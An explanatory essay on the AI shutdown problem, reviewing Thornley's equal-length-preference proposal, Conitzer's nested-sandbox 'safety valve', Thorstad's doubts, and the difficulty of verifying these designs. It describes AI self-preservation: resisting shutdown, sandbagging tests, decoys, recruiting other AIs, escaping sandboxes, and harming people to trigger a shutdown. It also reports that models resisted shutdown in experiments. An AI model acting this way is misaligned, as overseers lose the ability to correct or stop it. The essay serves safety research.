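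The theorems show that a safe, useful AI has to violate at least one of the conditions, not that such an AI is impossible. Some conditions would be silly to give up, since an AI that couldn't think one step ahead would be of little use. Thornley found no condition that developers could clearly violate while keeping the AI both useful and easy to shut down. He thought the condition that the AI can compare any two prospects deserved more work.

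### An AI with no preference about when it stops

Thornley's remedy is to train an AI to have preferences only between lives of the same length. It would prefer five discoveries to four in a life of either length, but have no preference between a short life and a long one, however many discoveries each contained. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent AI would prefer the long life if another discovery were added to it.

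An example shows why this could stop the AI from resisting. Suppose it makes five discoveries a day. If it doesn't resist, there is a 90% chance that people shut it down tonight, after one day, and a 10% chance that it runs for two days. Resisting reverses those odds but takes time, so the AI makes one fewer discovery today.

| | If it runs for one day | If it runs for two days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
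| Allow shutdown | 5 discoveries (90% likely) | 10 discoveries (10% likely) | 5.5 |
| Resist shutdown | 4 discoveries (10% likely) | 9 discoveries (90% likely) | 8.5 |

An ordinary AI compares the averages and resists. Thornley's AI ignores how likely each length is and compares the results within each column. Resisting leaves it one discovery worse off in both, so it allows the shutdown. The argument holds even if the AI's goals are bad, as long as resisting makes it worse off by its own standards. It doesn't cover an AI that can put itself out of reach without losing anything, for instance by moving its work to a faster data centre that happens to have no shutdown switch.

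The evidence so far comes mostly from very simple systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, in which small AI agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button to make the game last longer. The researchers reduced the reward for repeatedly choosing the same game length. The agents learned to choose each length almost equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length. This shows that training can produce the pattern in a toy world, where the agents have no overseers to deceive.

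Thorstad objects that the remedy makes an AI much less useful, because a longer life is often worth having. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets 100, while Thornley's agent extends it half the time and averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues score an agent only against the best result for the length of game it chose, and they accept that most people would measure usefulness differently.

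That is a drawback, but people may be able to avoid much of it. The AI's work suffers when it would do better by keeping itself running, but people could make that decision instead. A laboratory that wants a research agent to run for another week can leave it on. The drawback would be greater for a system that has to look after itself, such as a probe far from Earth.

Another proposal, from Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, would let the AI keep its preference for finishing its work but give the instruction to shut down absolute priority, so that no amount of other work could outweigh it. But if some way of working had even a one-in-a-billion chance of making the AI miss that instruction, an AI that took the priority literally would give up any amount of useful work to avoid the risk.

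### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers the opposite approach of making the AI want to be shut down. The AI's main goal would be its own shutdown, and its second goal, if it couldn't achieve that, would be to help people. An AI too weak to reach the off switch would get on with its work, while a dangerously capable one would reach the switch and turn itself off, like a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have explored a similar idea.

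Conitzer imagines two sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can affect), one inside the other. The outer one is as strong as its builders can make it. The inner one is deliberately weaker, so that any worrying ability is enough to get out of it, and the off switch sits between the two. If developers were worried about an AI getting unrestricted internet access, they could set up a web page that shut the AI down as soon as it visited. If they were worried about manipulation, they could include puzzles about what other people are thinking, since solving these should be easier than manipulating a real person.

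An AI designed to want to be halted has an incentive to show what it can do. In Mohseni's game, by contrast, a capable AI does badly on tests because people would halt it if it did well.

Making an AI want to be shut down also reverses the effect of the threat. The value of continued operation in the inequality for compliance becomes negative, so "cross this line and we'll shut you down" gives the AI a reason to cross the line. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an emergency shutdown after an AI killed ten people. An AI that wanted to be shut down and couldn't reach its switch might kill ten people to trigger that clause. Designers therefore have to make sure that the AI can always reach its switch more easily than it can cause a disaster.

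Conitzer goes through a long list of other ways in which the idea could fail:

- The AI might destroy the world to make sure that it stays off, or first create other AIs to check that the shutdown worked.
- It might delay its shutdown while it rearranges the world to make success more likely.
- It might help similar AIs to shut down, on the reasoning that if it helps them, they will probably help it.
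- If its goal is to press the button, it might find a way to press it without shutting down. If its goal is to be off, it might find a worse way than the button.
- People might come to depend on an AI that can't reach its switch, and then one day it does.
- Its training might not give it the intended goal. An AI that had also learned to finish every task it was given might postpone its shutdown until it had done so.

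Some of these problems have partial remedies. Designers could specify that the AI's goal is to shut down by pressing the button, quickly and with little effect on anything else, although nobody knows how to define "little effect" precisely. They could also choose puzzles that an AI would solve either immediately or never, which would make a sudden shutdown years later less likely.

Conitzer also sketches a proof that the design would prevent developers from building a dangerous AI, given four assumptions. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger. That AI must immediately escape and press the button. The developers must then stop building stronger AIs.

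The proof is simple, and he offers it mainly to show how much it has to assume. The second assumption fails if ability jumps between tests, as the hacking scores of OpenAI's models did in 2025. The fourth depends on the developer's willpower. A company whose new model switched itself off right away would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox a little and try again, and after a few rounds it might be as strong as the outer one.

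In another version, the AI's owner promises to shut it down once it has done a reasonable job. That brings back the problem of trust, since the better the AI works, the more the owner gains by breaking the promise and keeping the AI on.

### How likely is resistance?

All of these designs respond to a danger that Thorstad thinks others have not yet established. He asks whether there is good reason to expect an AI to resist when people ask it to stop actions that are about to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. He argues that the existing arguments for expecting resistance need much stronger assumptions and evidence, though he doesn't claim that AI will always accept shutdown.

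The coffee argument shows only that staying on helps an AI achieve one goal. An AI may have several goals, including respecting what people want, and these could outweigh getting the coffee. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, including serving coffee, which requires a living customer. Some leading models have resisted shutdown in experiments, although Thorstad notes that clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated the resistance.

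Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about situations that an AI never encountered in training. They assume that training leaves the AI equally likely to have any goal that fits its past behaviour. Since there are many ways to value staying on and only one way to be off, most of those goals favour staying on. Thorstad replies that modern AI systems apply what they have learned to new cases, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one.

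He replies that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the request. An AI might prefer to stay on until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, partly because the request is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose it values continuing at 10 if all goes well and at −500 if there is a disaster, and it thinks the chance of a disaster is 1%. Continuing is then worth 4.9 on average, so it prefers to stay on. If an urgent request raises its estimate of that chance to 10%, continuing is worth −41 on average, and it prefers to stop. The AI may also care about respecting requests for their own sake, in which case it would prefer not to tamper with the button, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

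This reply works well for an AI that learns something from the request. In the example, the request has to raise the AI's estimate above about 2%. An AI that knew far more than its overseers might move only from 1% to 1.5%, and continuing would still be worth 2.35. The off-switch game has the same weakness, which gets worse as the gap in capability grows. The remaining reason to comply is the AI's respect for people's wishes, and Thornley doubts that training reliably produces that respect.

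The theorems are valid, and Thorstad is right that they don't show how often real systems will meet their conditions. His standard suits his own question of whether the shutdown problem supports predictions of existential catastrophe, but it is too relaxed for someone deciding how to oversee a particular AI. He argues that disobedience need not be catastrophic, since his dog sometimes disobeys him but won't eat him. But most thresholds written by governments and companies cover harms well short of extinction, such as a crippling cyberattack, and for those an AI that sometimes ignored a request to stop would be dangerous enough.

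As with shutdown orders, precautions with greater downsides need stronger evidence. Training an AI to comply with clear shutdown requests makes sense even if resistance is unlikely, but halving its output to make it neutral about its lifespan may not.

### Was it built as claimed?

If a developer says it has built a condition into an AI, people have to judge whether it really did, rather than whether the AI will obey. At present, nobody can judge this with much confidence.

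Thornley describes a problem with the most direct approach, training an AI to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Developers could penalise the AI each time it blocked the button until it stopped, but it might have learned only to avoid blocking the button in that way, rather than not to tamper at all. A capable AI could also talk people out of pressing the button, build a decoy, get another AI to interfere or make a version of itself that ignored the shutdown signal. Developers could train against each of these and still not know whether the AI would avoid a method they hadn't thought of.

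Tests also couldn't show how strong the aversion was. If a model accepts shutdown in all of 300 independent tests, its developer can be about 95% confident that it would resist less than 1% of the time in similar situations. But when the shutdown that matters most comes, the AI may have far more to gain by resisting than it had in any test, and a model that recognised the tests could have passed them all anyway.

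The other designs are no easier to check from outside. An AI that chooses evenly between short and long tasks may have no preference about its lifespan, or it may have learned that evaluators look for an even split. If Conitzer's AI presses its button, people learn that it could escape and wanted to stop. If it doesn't, it may be too weak to escape the inner sandbox, or strong enough but with some other goal.

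An outside inspector would therefore need to see the finished model and how the developer trained it, including the rewards it used and the failures it corrected. As with a test of a model's refusals, she would also need evidence that nobody had changed the weights since. Even a cooperative developer could show her only what it had tried to build, so she would still want a switch that works without the AI's cooperation.
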